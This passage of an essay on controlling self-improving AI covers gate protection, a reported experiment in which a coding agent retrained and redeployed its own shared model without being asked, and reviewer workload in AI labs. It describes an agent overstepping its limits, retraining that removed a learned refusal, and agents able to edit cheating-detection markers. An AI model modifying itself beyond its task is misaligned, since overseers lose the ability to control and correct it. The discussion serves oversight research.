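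Wang and colleagues also consider an agent that can modify the gate, the rule that approves its changes. The gate then needs protection, and so does whatever protects it. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to it to preserve the cap. They do not claim to have fully solved the problem. For now, outside enforcement looks like the best option, because people can still improve the gate when they find a fault in it.

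### When an agent changes a model without being asked

A system can acquire update authority without anyone intending to grant it. In September 2026 the security company Irregular reported such a case in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. In a controlled experiment, a coding agent had the routine task of fixing an application that gave wrong answers. The agent and the application ran on the same language model. Although nobody had told it to train or replace anything, the agent retrained that model and put the new version into use, which changed the application and all future copies of the agent.

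Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the model and training tools, and less likely when the software offered an obvious fix. More capable models proposed retraining without any hint but sometimes failed to complete it. The experiments also showed that retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned.

The setting was artificial, so the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary companies. Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate engineering work, but together they produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. An access policy that covers each action separately would miss this.

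The systems described so far divide update authority in different ways.

| System | What it could change | What was out of its reach | What let a change take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine | All its software | Hardware and the laws of its surroundings | The machine's own proof |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' code, including the markers used to detect cheating | The archive and the choice of parents | An automatic test |
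| Statistical Gödel Machine | The model, training procedure or task code | The protected layer | A statistical certificate |
| Irregular's agent | The application and the shared model | Not clearly limited | The agent's own action |

A definition of control for the self-editing agent could start by listing everything that affects its future behaviour and naming a person responsible for each item. The agent could add notes and edit its tools without asking, as long as each change passes a check that the agent cannot modify. Two people would have to approve any change to its memory procedure, tests, goal, permissions or shutdown code.

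The system's owners could compare what is running with the record of approvals, and count any unexplained difference as a failure. They could also make 300 attempts to install unauthorised changes in a test copy, including changes that combine several permitted steps, and require the protections to block all 300. A clever agent may still find a kind of attempt the owners had not thought of, so a pass shows only that the protections blocked the kinds they tested.

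### The laboratory as a self-improving system

An AI company that uses its models to develop their successors is also a self-improving system, made up of people, models and computers. Riethmüller reports in *AIs that program themselves* that Sakana AI has founded a laboratory to develop systems that improve their own development, from architecture to training to evaluation. Its four-phase programme extends to fully autonomous AI research. Including evaluation matters for control because the systems would then influence the tests that their successors have to pass.

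In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the system under study helped to produce the measurement. Outsiders could check the estimate by rating a random sample of the work, and a sample of 300 pieces would give a margin of error of about five percentage points.

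How much automation speeds up the work depends on both the share automated and how long the rest takes. If 26 per cent of a fixed set of tasks took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole set would be finished 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If people kept only 10 per cent of the work, the limit would be ten times as fast. As the other work speeds up, the work that people keep increasingly limits the pace, so a company in a race has a growing reason to hand that over too.

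Some companies have promised stronger precautions if automated AI research reaches certain thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the "high" threshold at a model that helps every OpenAI researcher, relative to their work in 2024, as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. One sign of the "critical" threshold was a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. These thresholds measure what a model can do and how fast research moves, but not who has authority over updates. A laboratory could pass both while people still approved every important change. If a weaker model were able to edit its own tests, a laboratory could lose control well before reaching either threshold.

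No fixed share of decisions gives people control of the process. People could keep control while making only 1 per cent of a laboratory's decisions, if those included every change to the training goals, tests, access rights and releases. But if the models chose the rewards and tests, people could make 74 per cent of the decisions and still have no control over what the models become.

The number of decisions matters mainly because people have limited time. Suppose the laboratory's models produce 50,000 proposals a week, and 100 reviewers can each examine 20 carefully. Together they can examine 2,000, or 4 per cent. If 500 proposals affect goals, tests, access or releases, the reviewers can decide all of those and check a random 1,500 of the others. If 1 per cent of the other 49,500 are faulty, the sample will contain about 15 faulty proposals. A sample that size is enough to estimate how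 common faults are, but about 480 faulty proposals outside it will go through unless automatic tests catch them.

Somebody also has to decide which proposals belong among the 500. If a model sorts them, it can put an important change in the pile that people rarely read, even by mistake. The reviewers should therefore record how many proposals in their random sample should have been in the other group.

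People can also keep the formal right to decide while losing the ability to use it. A reviewer who approves every proposal delays updates without controlling them. A laboratory could test its reviewers by secretly adding 100 deliberately flawed proposals to the queue over a year and requiring them to reject at least 95. Half the flawed proposals could come with a model's summary and half with only the underlying evidence. If reviewers caught 95 per cent of the flaws with the evidence but only 60 per cent with the summary, the model that writes the summaries would in effect be making many of the decisions.
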